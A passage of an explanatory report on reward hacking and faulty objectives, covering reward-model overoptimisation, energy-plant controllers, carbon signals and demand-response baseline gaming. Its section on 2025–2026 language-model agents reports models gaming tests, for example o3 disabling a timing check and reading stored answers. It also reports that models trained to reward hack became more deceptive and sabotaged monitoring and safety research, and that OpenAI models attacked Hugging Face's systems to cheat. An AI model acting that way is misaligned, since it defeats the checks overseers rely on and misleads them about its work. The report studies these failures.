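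*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for far more capable systems. It gives conditions under which nearly any objective that judges only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, while limiting its capability by the right amount produces valuable results. As with early stopping, the right amount is hard to determine.

### Over-optimised reward models

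Developers of language models often train them against a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in this setting. Because human judgements are expensive, they used one large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured the gold score.

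They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. In the other, called best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. They measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

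reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy model. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula with n up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. That sixtyfold increase moved d only from about 2.4 to 3.2, so brute-force sampling is a slow way to optimise harder.

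Stronger optimisation can make predicted scores too optimistic without making the outcome worse. Suppose an engineer picks the best of many operating plans using a simulator whose errors are random, normally distributed and as large as the real differences between plans. On average, half of the winning plan's predicted advantage is real, so a plan with a higher predicted score still tends to be better. The true score falls only if something else goes wrong. Gao and colleagues attribute such falls mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger proxy models and more preference data both made the fall less severe.

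One of their results is evidence against the simple argument, though weak evidence because it compares only two model sizes. They optimised language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. This may be compatible with the findings of Pan and colleagues, whose smallest networks perhaps could not represent the harmful strategy at all, whereas both language models could already write the kind of answer that the proxy scored too highly.

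Gao and colleagues also tried penalising KL divergence from the original model. In their setup, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early and did not improve the score available at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Later work has extended these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They derived a ceiling on the true gain that grows roughly as

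√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Beyond a K of about log M, further optimisation brings no more true improvement and risks making things worse. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain followed √log M closely, although log M without the root fitted almost as well. Multiplying the data by 500 raises √log M by only 40%, so collecting more data is an expensive way to make hard optimisation safe.

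### Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

AI systems can still exploit a scoring system when they understand what people want, though more capable systems may understand this better. Unlike the CoastRunners agent, which had no concept of a boat race, a modern language model can explain the purpose of its task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The model instead wrote code that found the correct answer already stored in the scoring system and disabled the timing check. When METR asked whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered no ten times out of ten.

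METR also tested different instructions on another task, with 20 runs for each wording. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results. The model planned to reward hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended. The differences are too small to interpret with so few runs, but none of the instructions solved the problem, so understanding the designer's intention was not enough to make the model follow it.

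The frequency of reward hacking varied widely with the task. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on one collection of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another. In the second collection, the model could see the entire scoring function and the tasks were harder, and METR suggests both as possible explanations. A model's rate on one set of tasks therefore does not reliably predict its behaviour on others.

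Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, examined whether training causes exploitation. They built eight test settings, including a sales assistant that can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. They compared four pairs of models, each consisting of a model and a version of it with additional reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The additional training raised the rate of exploitation by between 32% and 170%, though some of the models without it struggled to complete the harder tasks and so had fewer chances to exploit anything. Letting a model reason for longer had a much weaker effect, with mixed results across settings.

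These results suggest that how much a model exploits depends on what it learned to do for reward, as well as on its general ability. The comparison between developers also fits this. Grok 4 had the highest rate and two Claude models the lowest, although all three were among the most capable models of 2025. Rogero finds the wider evidence mixed. The software company Cursor and ImpossibleBench, a coding test, both found that more capable models generally exploit more, though each found an exception in one developer's models. SpecBench, a test of longer coding projects, found the opposite. There is stronger evidence that exploits have become more sophisticated.

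According to Rogero's summary, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) found that a model that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable worked better, though the researchers recommend it only alongside other safeguards.

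Testing whether more capable models exploit more requires a measure of capability that exploitation does not distort, and such measures are becoming hard to get. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted detected cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. It detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

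According to Rogero, in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on a test.

### What carries over to plant control

None of these experiments involved an energy plant, but the geometric explanation applies to one. A plant has capacity limits, and objectives that agree while there is slack can conflict once a store is full or a machine is at maximum output. The argument about reaching more behaviours also applies if "stronger" means having more plans to choose from, since the added plans can include a worse one that scores better under the formula. A faster solver does not add this risk, because a linear-programme solver already finds the best-scoring plan among those allowed.

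In the small heat network with alternating electricity prices, the programme can produce the wasteful plan of starting the CHP unit every second hour only because it can switch the unit hourly. If it can switch the unit only every four hours, the average price over each period is 9 cents, just above the break-even price, and the cheapest plan runs the unit continuously. The finer time step makes the optimiser stronger, but it makes the plan worse for the operator because the objective leaves out starts. Pan and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave the traffic agent finer control.

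Many industrial controllers are weak optimisers. If a controller can only adjust two temperature thresholds within narrow bands, an engineer can simulate the whole range and look for bad results. But a controller with few actions is not necessarily weak. The agent in the epidemic task exploited its proxy with only three actions, which form more than 10⁹⁵ possible sequences over a run of 200 steps. The Darmstadt agent's safeguards, such as the minimum running time for the CHP units, probably restrict it more than its short list of actions does.

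The findings about language models apply less well to industrial control. The measured exploitation rates come mostly from software tasks, so they can't be used to estimate how often a boiler controller will exploit its reward. A conventional controller learns only from temperatures, prices and a reward, so the hope that more capable models will better understand what their designers intended does not apply to it. The findings would apply more directly if a plant used a language-model agent to write or tune its control software. Such an agent might alter the test instead of improving the controller, especially if it could read the scoring code.

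Good results from a small or briefly trained controller do not guarantee that its successor will behave well. Engineers who enlarge the network, add sensors, shorten the time step or train for longer should repeat their tests on quantities outside the reward, such as the number of starts and the supply temperature. They should also keep earlier versions, because the one with the highest reward may not be the best.

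## Measures that leave out part of the goal

An objective function can go wrong by omitting a quantity that matters. If the optimiser can improve its score by giving up some of that quantity, it will. The heat-plant controller, for example, cut its energy bill by letting the supply temperature drop, because its objective left that temperature out. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who calls such omissions one of the most common patterns in faulty objectives.

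### When an omission becomes costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a machine keeps optimising an incomplete objective. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and utility U, the true objective, increases with each of them. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with each attribute. Once C(s) reaches 0, more of one attribute means less of another. The machine maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

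If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, and improve its score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and because users have limited attention, their squares can total at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each (invented values), so utility is 16. As the optimiser shifts resources to revenue and quality, utility rises to 20, with all four attributes at 5. It then falls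 to about 14, with revenue and quality at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, whichever two attributes the proxy included, optimising it eventually reduced utility.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that the possible states above any given level of utility form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns, where each attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it uses, are roughly enough to meet this condition. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. When both conditions hold, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, whichever algorithm is used.

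Quantities in industrial plants can rarely fall far enough to meet that condition. Water in a heating network cannot get colder than its surroundings, and many plants have a safety system that takes over well before that. The losses are therefore finite, but the simpler result about lowest values still matters. If supply temperatures may range from 65 to 75 °C, hotter water costs more, and the objective omits temperature, an engineer should expect the plant to run near 65 °C most of the time. Because the lower limit becomes the normal operating point, it should be a temperature at which the factory can run every day.

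Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to make the machine hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a true gain. This is difficult when nobody has a full list of what the objective omits. The other is to revise the proxy regularly so that it includes the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of the limit used up:

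sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

On the website, this is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers had picked the right two attributes. Their mistake was to keep the same proxy after all four had reached 5. Revising the proxy works only if someone checks the omitted quantities at each review and the machine changes things slowly enough between reviews.

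It also requires that the machine give up an attribute the proxy omits only when doing so gains something the proxy includes. Without that assumption, the only safe policy in the model is to switch the machine off immediately.

### A renewable target that counts wasted power

Kittel and Schill (2022), in *Renewable energy targets and unintended storage cycling*, found that the cheapest plan for meeting a renewable electricity target may do so partly by wasting power. Many governments set targets for the share of electricity that comes from renewable sources, and planners use optimisation models to find the cheapest way to meet them. Such a model chooses how much wind, solar, conventional and storage capacity to build, and how to run it in every hour of a year. It minimises total cost, with the renewable target as a constraint.

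One example is an hour in which wind and sun could supply more than the entire demand of 100 MWh. The obvious plan is to generate 100 MWh and curtail the rest (leave it unused). But if there is also a store that can charge and discharge at 10 MW and returns 80% of the energy put into it, the model can generate 102 MWh, send 92 MWh directly to consumers and put 10 MWh into the store. The store discharges 8 MWh in the same hour, which brings the supply to 100 MWh.

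Consumers get the same amount of electricity as they would have got anyway, and storage loses the other 2 MWh. The constraint still counts 102 MWh of renewable generation towards the annual target. Charging and discharging a store costs far less than building another wind turbine, so the cheapest solution wastes surplus power. The constraint measures renewable generation but leaves out how much of it anyone can use.

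Whether this pays depends on who has to make up for storage losses. Let R be annual renewable generation, D annual demand, ℓ annual storage losses and φ the target share. Kittel and Schill compare three rules:

| Who covers storage losses | Constraint | Progress towards an 80% target from wasting 2 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional plants | R ≥ φD | 2 MWh |
| Both, in proportion to the target | R ≥ φ(D + ℓ) | 0.4 MWh |
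| Renewables | R ≥ φD + ℓ | 0 |

Under the proportional rule, wasting 2 MWh raises renewable generation by 2 MWh but also raises the requirement by 1.6 MWh. This weakens the incentive to waste power but doesn't remove it. The model cycled its storage most under this rule because it had to waste more power to get the same relief from the requirement.

Kittel and Schill compared the rules in a simple model loosely based on Germany, with an annual demand of 520 TWh and a renewable energy target of 80%. Carbon dioxide emissions were 25% higher when conventional plants covered all losses than when renewables did, and 6% higher under the proportional rule. In both cases the model built less wind capacity, so coal plants ran more when renewable power was scarce.

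Wasted power accounts for only part of this increase, because both incomplete rules also set a weaker target. Suppose demand is 1,000 MWh and ordinary, useful storage loses 20 MWh, so total generation must be 1,020 MWh. The three rules require 800, 816 and 820 MWh of renewable generation, which leaves 220, 204 and 200 MWh for conventional plants. Conventional generation is therefore 10% higher under the first rule and 2% higher under the second than under the third, even though no power is wasted on purpose. Kittel and Schill also analyse the two effects separately, but they consider the combined figures the relevant ones for practical modelling.

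They recommend making renewables cover all storage losses. Each megawatt-hour wasted then raises the requirement by a megawatt-hour, so wasting power adds cost without bringing the target closer. The drawback is that the target becomes slightly stricter than those most governments have set. In their model, the plan that met an 80% target under this rule had a renewable share of just over 81% under the proportional rule, which is closer to how official targets define the share.

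Kittel and Schill expect that forbidding the store to charge and discharge in the same hour would work poorly, although they did not test this. The model could still waste power by charging in one hour and discharging in the next, which would be harder to spot. Replacing the renewable target with a limit on carbon emissions would remove the incentive to waste power, but it would also change the question under study, since the cheapest way to cut emissions may be to replace coal with gas.

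### Is unintended storage cycling reward hacking?

Kittel and Schill do not use the term reward hacking. They call the cycling a modelling artefact that does not relate to real-world storage. Cycling in a planning model wastes no real power. It also differs from most examples of reward hacking because the flaw is in a constraint rather than in the reward.

Still, it is reasonable to interpret this as reward hacking by a planning model. The modellers want renewable power to replace fossil fuels, and their constraint uses renewable generation as a proxy for this. The cheapest plan raises the proxy by generating electricity that replaces nothing, so the constraint does not protect the goal.

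If the plan were built, a real operator would normally have no reason to run storage this way and would curtail the surplus, unless some payment rewarded the waste. The country would then have too little wind capacity and would miss its target. Anyone who knew of the problem could prevent this by checking the hourly results for simultaneous charging and discharging. Kittel and Schill received confirmation that users of more than a dozen European energy models had seen the artefact, though they do not claim that it affected published studies.

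### Power usage effectiveness

Data-centre operators often judge the efficiency of their buildings by power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total power / IT power

IT power is what the servers and other computing equipment draw. The rest of the site's power is overhead, mostly for cooling. A lower PUE means less overhead per kilowatt of IT power, and a site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.

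Suppose a site draws 1,300 kW, of which 1,000 kW goes to IT equipment, so its PUE is 1.30. A controller whose objective is to lower PUE lets the air entering the servers get warmer, which saves 40 kW of cooling power. The fans inside the servers then speed up to keep the chips cool and draw another 60 kW. The site now draws 1,320 kW. But the server fans count as IT equipment, so IT power has risen to 1,060 kW and PUE has fallen to 1.25.

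| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling and other overhead | 300 kW | 260 kW |
| IT power, including server fans | 1,000 kW | 1,060 kW |
| Total power | 1,300 kW | 1,320 kW |
| PUE | 1.30 | 1.25 |

These figures are invented. In a real data centre, the balance would depend on the servers and on how warm the air gets, and with a moderate temperature increase the cooling system might well save more power than the fans add. Operators cannot tell from PUE whether it did, because PUE doesn't measure how much of the IT power does useful work. PUE equals 1 plus the ratio of overhead to IT power, so wasting electricity inside the servers lowers it. In this example, PUE would have fallen even if the overhead had risen by up to 18 kW.

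The simplest remedy is to minimise total power for a given amount of computing. If the amount of computing varies too much for this, the operator can count server fans as part of the overhead, which requires separate readings for the fans. Suppose the fans drew 50 kW at first and 110 kW afterwards, while the other IT equipment drew 950 kW throughout. The corrected ratio would then rise from 1.37 to 1.39, matching the rise in the site's consumption. PUE remains a good guide to changes that do not affect the servers, such as installing a more efficient pump.

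### Average and marginal carbon intensity

Data centres, hydrogen producers and some factories can move part of their electricity use to other hours or places. If they want to cut emissions this way, their software needs a figure for the carbon dioxide associated with each megawatt-hour, which is called carbon intensity. There are two common ways to calculate it:

average intensity = total emissions / total generation

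marginal intensity = change in emissions / change in demand

Average emissions intensity divides the emissions of all power plants among all consumers, while marginal intensity reflects only the plants that change their output when demand changes. Companies usually use the average to report the emissions from their electricity use, but as an objective for shifting demand, it doesn't account for which plants respond.

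*Can Carbon-Aware Electric Load Shifting Reduce Emissions?* (Jiang, Huber and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a grid of three generators. The cheapest can supply 25 MW, the next 20 MW and the most expensive 10 MW. Demand is 48 MW, so the most expensive generator supplies the last 3 MW and adjusts its output to small changes in demand. The paper compares two versions of this grid. In one, the cheapest generator emits 1 tonne per megawatt-hour, the next 0.6 and the most expensive 0.2. In the other, the cheapest emits 0.2 and the most expensive 1.

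| | Cheapest generator is dirtiest | Cheapest generator is cleanest |
|---|---|---|
| Average intensity (tonnes per MWh) | about 0.8 | about 0.4 |
| Marginal intensity (tonnes per MWh) | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If a data centre moved one megawatt-hour of work from the first grid to the second, its emissions calculated from average intensity would fall by more than a third of a tonne, but actual emissions would rise by 0.8 tonnes.

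Jiang and colleagues simulated consumers who lower their demand according to average carbon intensity, and found that they saved the most electricity where each megawatt-hour saved avoided the least carbon dioxide. Where the cheapest generator was the dirtiest, consumers cut demand by a third, but emissions fell by only 21%. Where the cheapest generator was the cleanest, they cut demand by less than 3%, although each megawatt-hour saved avoided about twice as much carbon dioxide.

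Average and marginal carbon intensity also disagree on real grids. Sukprasert, Bashir and colleagues (2024), in *On the Implications of Choosing Average versus Marginal Carbon Intensity Signals*, compared hourly data for 65 regions in 2022. In 36 of them, the two measures were negatively correlated over the day, so hours that looked clean by one tended to look dirty by the other. Only about 1.5% of the regions had a strong positive correlation.

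They then simulated one-hour computing jobs that could wait up to 24 hours. Measured by the signal used to choose the hours, emissions fell by 18% with average intensity and 11% with marginal intensity, but in both cases they rose when measured by the other signal. Moving jobs between regions cut emissions on both signals, by about 87% on the chosen one and by less on the other.

These results show that the choice of signal matters, but they do not show which signal is right, because Sukprasert and colleagues had no independent measurement of how emissions changed. They compared average data from one company, Electricity Maps, with marginal estimates from another, WattTime, and both companies have since had a commercial stake in the dispute.

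### Which signal to use

The case for marginal intensity is that it describes the effect of a decision. WattTime's *Average vs. Marginal Emissions* quotes a 2022 paper by Matthew Kotchen and colleagues, which says that the effect of shifting demand depends on which plants ramp up or down in response. Researchers who do not sell data have made similar arguments. *Using Geographic Load Shifting to Reduce Carbon Emissions* (2022) reports that marginal intensity by location outperformed average intensity, curtailment and electricity prices for moving data-centre work between places. *A Cherry-Picking Approach to Large Load Shaping for More Effective Carbon Reduction* (2026) describes average intensity as suitable for accounting but not for planning load a day ahead, because it ignores the grid's limits and its response to large changes.

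The main objection to marginal intensity is that nobody can observe it. Providers have to estimate what would have happened if demand had changed, and different models can give very different estimates. *Let's Wait Awhile* (2021) acknowledged that marginal intensity better captures cause and effect, but used average intensity because the marginal data were too uncertain. Google's load-shifting system also used the average. In *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity*, Wiesner and Kao (2025) quote WattTime's admission that marginal emissions "are not directly measurable" and note that Electricity Maps has stopped supplying marginal data. Electricity Maps' *Optimizing electricity consumption with a marginal signal* adds that the leading reporting standards require average intensity.

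That last point doesn't settle much, because a good way to divide up existing emissions can still be a poor guide to changing them. Wiesner and Kao themselves say that average intensity obscures how power systems work. They would prefer grid operators to publish how much surplus power is available. Marginal intensity may be near zero while solar farms are curtailing their output, but consumers can't tell from it how much more power they can use before a gas plant has to start.

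The size of a change in demand poses a serious problem for marginal intensity. *One number per hour is not enough* (Shi and Yan, 2026) modelled the fossil-fuel plants of PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, for every hour of 2025. It calculated how emissions would change if a data centre raised its demand by 50 MW to 1 GW, and compared this with the marginal intensity before the increase.

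In one January hour, the first plant to respond to a change in demand would have been a coal plant emitting 0.96 tonnes per megawatt-hour, but it could supply only 47.5 MW more. If the data centre needed another 100 MW, a gas plant emitting 0.40 tonnes per megawatt-hour would supply the rest, giving the additional power an overall intensity of 0.66. The marginal signal of 0.96 was therefore 45% too high for this increase, but it was correct for a decrease of 100 MW because the coal plant could reduce its output by that much alone.

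For increases of 50 MW, marginal intensity was off by more than 10% in 7% to 12% of hours, depending on the month. For 1 GW, it was off by that much in 60% to 83% of hours in every month except July, when the figure was 42%. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel over a month, so reporting only monthly totals can make the signal look more accurate than it is for hourly decisions. Shi and Yan recommend that grid operators publish separate figures for increases and decreases of several standard sizes.

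Average intensity was a worse guide to the effect of new demand. In January it was 0.35 tonnes per megawatt-hour, while a 100 MW increase in demand caused 0.65 tonnes per megawatt-hour, because nuclear and renewable plants lower the average but do not respond to the increase. Over the year, average-based reporting would have left 47% to 59% of the added emissions for other consumers to report. These figures come from a model without transmission limits, in which coal plants respond to changes in demand much more often than PJM's published data indicate, so the exact percentages may not apply to the real grid.

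Shi and Yan also describe a study by Gorka and colleagues that simulated data centres on a test grid. Shifting load by marginal intensity was the only strategy that reduced total emissions. Shifting it by average-based signals left emissions almost unchanged or slightly higher, while moving about 1% of reported emissions onto other consumers. The result favours marginal intensity, but a simulation can calculate it exactly, so the study does not resolve the objection that real estimates are unreliable. Marginal intensity was useless for accounting, because it assigned consumers more than twice the emissions the system produced.

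The evidence favours using marginal intensity to decide when and where to use electricity, at least for small loads, and average intensity to divide up total emissions afterwards. But if a company uses both, its best decisions may raise its reported emissions. If managers' bonuses depend on the reported figure, they have a reason to go back to scheduling by the average. Shi and Yan suggest that companies report the emissions they cause alongside the standard figure.

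Large consumers can also check a planned shift before relying on it. *LACE-S* (2026), which proposes another carbon signal, describes the emissions estimated from any such signal as a proxy for the true reduction, because the grid operator calculates the signal before consumers respond. It tests a shift by recalculating which plants would run after it and comparing total emissions. This requires a model of the grid, which most factories do not have. They can instead limit shifting to hours when the grid operator reports surplus renewable power, as California's operator does.

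Even an accurate marginal signal omits the long-term effects of shifting demand. Sukprasert and colleagues point out that a scheduler in Virginia would move work to the night, when marginal intensity was lower. If enough consumers did this, grid planners might have to add capacity for hours without sunshine, and that capacity might burn gas. Researchers have developed long-run marginal rates that include such changes, but these are not available for most regions.

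## Payments and baselines the system can influence

Suppose a factory rewards its heat-plant controller for using less gas than in the previous week, and deducts nothing when use goes up. A controller that cuts consumption from 100 to 85 MWh a week and keeps it there earns a reward only once. One that alternates between 100 and 80 MWh earns a reward for saving 20 MWh every second week, even though it uses more gas on average (90 MWh a week). The reward is based on the right quantity and the meter is accurate, but the controller's consumption each week sets the baseline for the next.

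This fault occurs whenever a reward depends on a reference value, or on a need, that the agent's own actions can change. The agent can then earn a reward for solving a problem it created. Let x be the agent's consumption, b the reference value, x⁰ what consumption would have been without the reward, and p the payment per unit. The payment splits into two parts:

p (b − x) = p (x⁰ − x) + p (b − x⁰)

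The first part pays for a real reduction and the second for the error in the reference. Random errors tend to cancel out over time. If the agent can raise b, however, it can profit from the error, and raising b may be cheaper than lowering x.

### Demand-response baselines

Demand-response programmes pay consumers to use less electricity when power is scarce. Nobody can observe how much a consumer would have used otherwise, so many programmes estimate a baseline from the consumer's use on recent days. They then pay for the difference between the baseline and actual consumption. The baseline usually excludes event days, when the consumer sold a reduction.

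Suppose the baseline is the average of the last n ordinary days, and a consumer uses one extra megawatt-hour on each of them at a cost of c. The baseline rises by one megawatt-hour, so the consumer earns an extra p on each of the next m event days. This is profitable when

m · p > n · c

With a ten-day baseline, a cost of €100 and a payment of €200, inflating the baseline is profitable only if there are more than five event days. Leaving event days out of the baseline makes the problem worse, because a consumer who sells a reduction every day can keep an inflated baseline for a long time.

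Wang and Tang (2020), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs*, modelled the customer's choice as a Markov decision process, the type of sequential problem reinforcement learning addresses. In their model, a rational customer used too much electricity on ordinary days and too little on event days.

### Paper mills and a gas plant

Companies have exploited baselines without any learning software. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale electricity markets. Its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, that normally generated nearly all its own electricity. In July 2007, on a consultancy's advice, the mill turned its generator down for the five days that set its baseline. It expected to spend $120,000 on replacement power and recover this within a week.

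The mill then returned to normal operation and offered a reduction every working day. The market accepted nearly all of these offers, so the baseline hardly changed for six months. FERC's enforcement staff concluded that electricity consumers had paid $3.3 million for reductions that never happened, and that the mill had received $2.8 million of this. The mill admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. It agreed to return the money and pay a $10 million penalty, though FERC accepted about $3 million in total because the mill was bankrupt. A second mill in the programme, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, agreed to a $5 million penalty in FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), also without admitting or denying the allegations.

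A more recent case involved much more money. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) concerns a Linde plant in Indiana that separates air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon. The regional grid operator, MISO, calculated the plant's baseline consumption from ordinary days within the past 45. Linde worked out that seven days of high consumption would set the baseline for the next 38. It then ran the plant at a lower level for those 38 days, as it had already planned to do, and sold the difference from the baseline as a reduction. With n = 7 and m = 38, inflating a baseline is profitable once the payment exceeds about 18% of the cost of the extra consumption.

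From 2020, Linde also ran some equipment solely to raise its baseline and vented the resulting gases into the air. Unlike the storage cycling in Kittel and Schill's planning model, this wasted real electricity. Linde agreed to repay $48.5 million and pay a $10.5 million penalty, without admitting or denying the alleged violations.

For consumers who sold a reduction every day and so had no ordinary days, MISO's formula used the five highest days of the past 45. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2023) describes a steel mill in Arkansas that began offering a very small reduction every day, which triggered this rule and increased its payments.

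### A battery controller that inflates its baseline

A battery controller can inflate a baseline automatically, which used to take effort. *Model Predictive Control-Based Battery Scheduling and Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines* (Ellman and Xiao, 2019) simulates a home in Honolulu with solar panels and a 27 kWh battery. The controller plans 35 days ahead to minimise the household's electricity bill minus its demand-response payments. Demand-response events run from 5 to 9 p.m., and the programme pays for the average reduction in each month.

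| Monthly payment per kW | Baseline load (kW) | Load during events (kW) | Reduction paid for (kW) | Share due to a higher baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | – |
| $2 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 66% |
| $10 | 4.8 | −1.7 | 6.4 | 73% |

A negative load means the home exported power. At the higher rate, the utility paid for a reduction of 6.4 kW but received only 1.8 kW. The home had inflated its baseline by drawing an extra 4.7 kW on the ordinary evenings used to set it. Multiplying the payment by five increased the real reduction less than fourfold, while baseline inflation grew almost fivefold. The exact split between real reduction and baseline inflation depends on how the battery would have run without the programme, and Ellman and Xiao chose a simple, realistic schedule from several that were equally cheap.

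The controller inflated its baseline without being instructed to, because the payment formula rewarded it for doing so. Ellman and Xiao point out that a battery's owner might be unaware of this strategy. A reinforcement learning agent with the same reward would have the same incentive, but to discover the strategy it would need training episodes long enough to include both the days that set the baseline and the events in which a higher baseline raises the payment.

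### An agent that created the need for its own product

Learning agents in simulated markets for grid services have found a related strategy of influencing how much the grid operator has to buy. One such service is reactive power, the part of alternating current that delivers no net energy but helps keep voltage within its limits. Generators have to supply it close to where the grid needs it. A grid operator can buy it in a local market using optimal power flow, which calculates the cheapest purchases that keep every voltage and line load within limits.

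In 2021, a team of energy researchers simulated such a market on a rural grid with 97 connection points. Their agent controlled nine electrical loads in one corner of the grid, which made up about 12% of the grid's load capacity. It could change when the loads consumed power but not their total consumption. It also owned nine generators in the same area, with 4% of the grid's generating capacity, but could not control their output or prices. Its reward was the generators' profit from reactive power, minus a penalty for commands that the loads could not carry out.

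The researchers trained 15 agents and tested each on twelve weeks of data not used in training. On average, the generators' profit was 323% higher than when the loads followed their normal pattern, and their market share was about 40% higher. The simulation recorded an average of 2,216 overloaded lines and 3,103 cases of low voltage with the agents in control, compared with three overloaded lines and no voltage violations with the normal pattern. All 15 agents increased both profits and violations.

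The agents had learned to create demand for reactive power by straining the local grid with their loads. The market calculation treated the grid's limits as absolute, so the operator had to buy whatever reactive power was needed to stay within them. Overloaded lines also kept out more distant competitors. The generators never changed their behaviour, so a regulator who examined only their bids would have found nothing unusual.

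The researchers call this an economic attack. It can also be interpreted as reward hacking of the market's rule, which pays for reactive power as a proxy for keeping the grid healthy.

The set-up made exploitation easier than it would be on most real grids. The researchers expected the market to be vulnerable, and they tripled all loads so that the agent could cause violations, a change they call quite unrealistic. The grid operator had no voltage-control equipment of its own. The agents also trained on a model of the whole grid, which a real market participant would probably not have. Results varied widely between the 15 agents, and a second learning algorithm found no profitable strategy at all. The experiment shows that a learning agent can discover this kind of loophole when rewarded only for profit, but not how common such loopholes are. The researchers suggest that a less heavily loaded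 grid and softer limits would remove the weakness, though they did not test this. They propose that grid operators use the method to search for loopholes.

### Increase-decrease gaming

A similar incentive exists in Europe's wholesale electricity markets. Most European countries have a single electricity price for each delivery period, set the day before as if the power lines inside the country had no limits. If the resulting schedule would overload a line, the grid operator changes the schedule through redispatch. The operator buys extra generation on one side of the bottleneck and sells power back to generators on the other side, which then produce less.

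In an invented example, a country has surplus wind power in the north and most of its consumers in the south, and the transmission line between them is full. The day-ahead price is €50 per megawatt-hour. Power is worth less in the north, so generators there can buy back what they sold for €30 during redispatch. A northern gas plant with running costs of €60 should stay off, but it can still profit by selling 10 MW a day ahead at €50 and buying the same amount back at €30. It earns €200 an hour without producing anything.

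Without the gas plant's offer, a southern plant would have sold the 10 MW and the line would have been less congested. The operator now has to buy 10 MW in the south during redispatch. If this costs €55 per megawatt-hour, the operator pays €550 an hour, recovers €300 from the gas plant and loses €250.

This strategy is called increase-decrease (inc-dec) gaming. *The inc-dec game and how to mitigate it* (Holmberg, 2024) also describes the reverse strategy, in which a plant on the side that is short of power stays out of the day-ahead market to sell to the operator later at a higher price.

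Researchers disagree about whether this requires market power, the ability to move prices. The gas plant in the example takes both prices as given, so predictable price differences are enough in principle, as Holmberg argues. But market power can make the problem much more expensive. Holmberg cites an estimate by Britain's energy regulator that inc-dec gaming at the bottleneck between Scotland and England added £19–36 million to redispatch costs, while gaming related to market power added £106–115 million.

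In *Model Design for the Analysis of Market-Based Redispatch*, Zobernig (2023) trained a reinforcement learning agent to sell power in the day-ahead market and in redispatch under two payment rules. When the operator reimbursed only the costs of redispatch, the agent sold as much as it could a day ahead and made most of its profit there. When generators could set their own redispatch prices, it sold less a day ahead, which increased congestion, and made most of its profit from redispatch. Zobernig concludes that gaming is a risk only when a participant has market power, but the agent was a monopolist, so the results cannot show whether participants without market power would also game the system.

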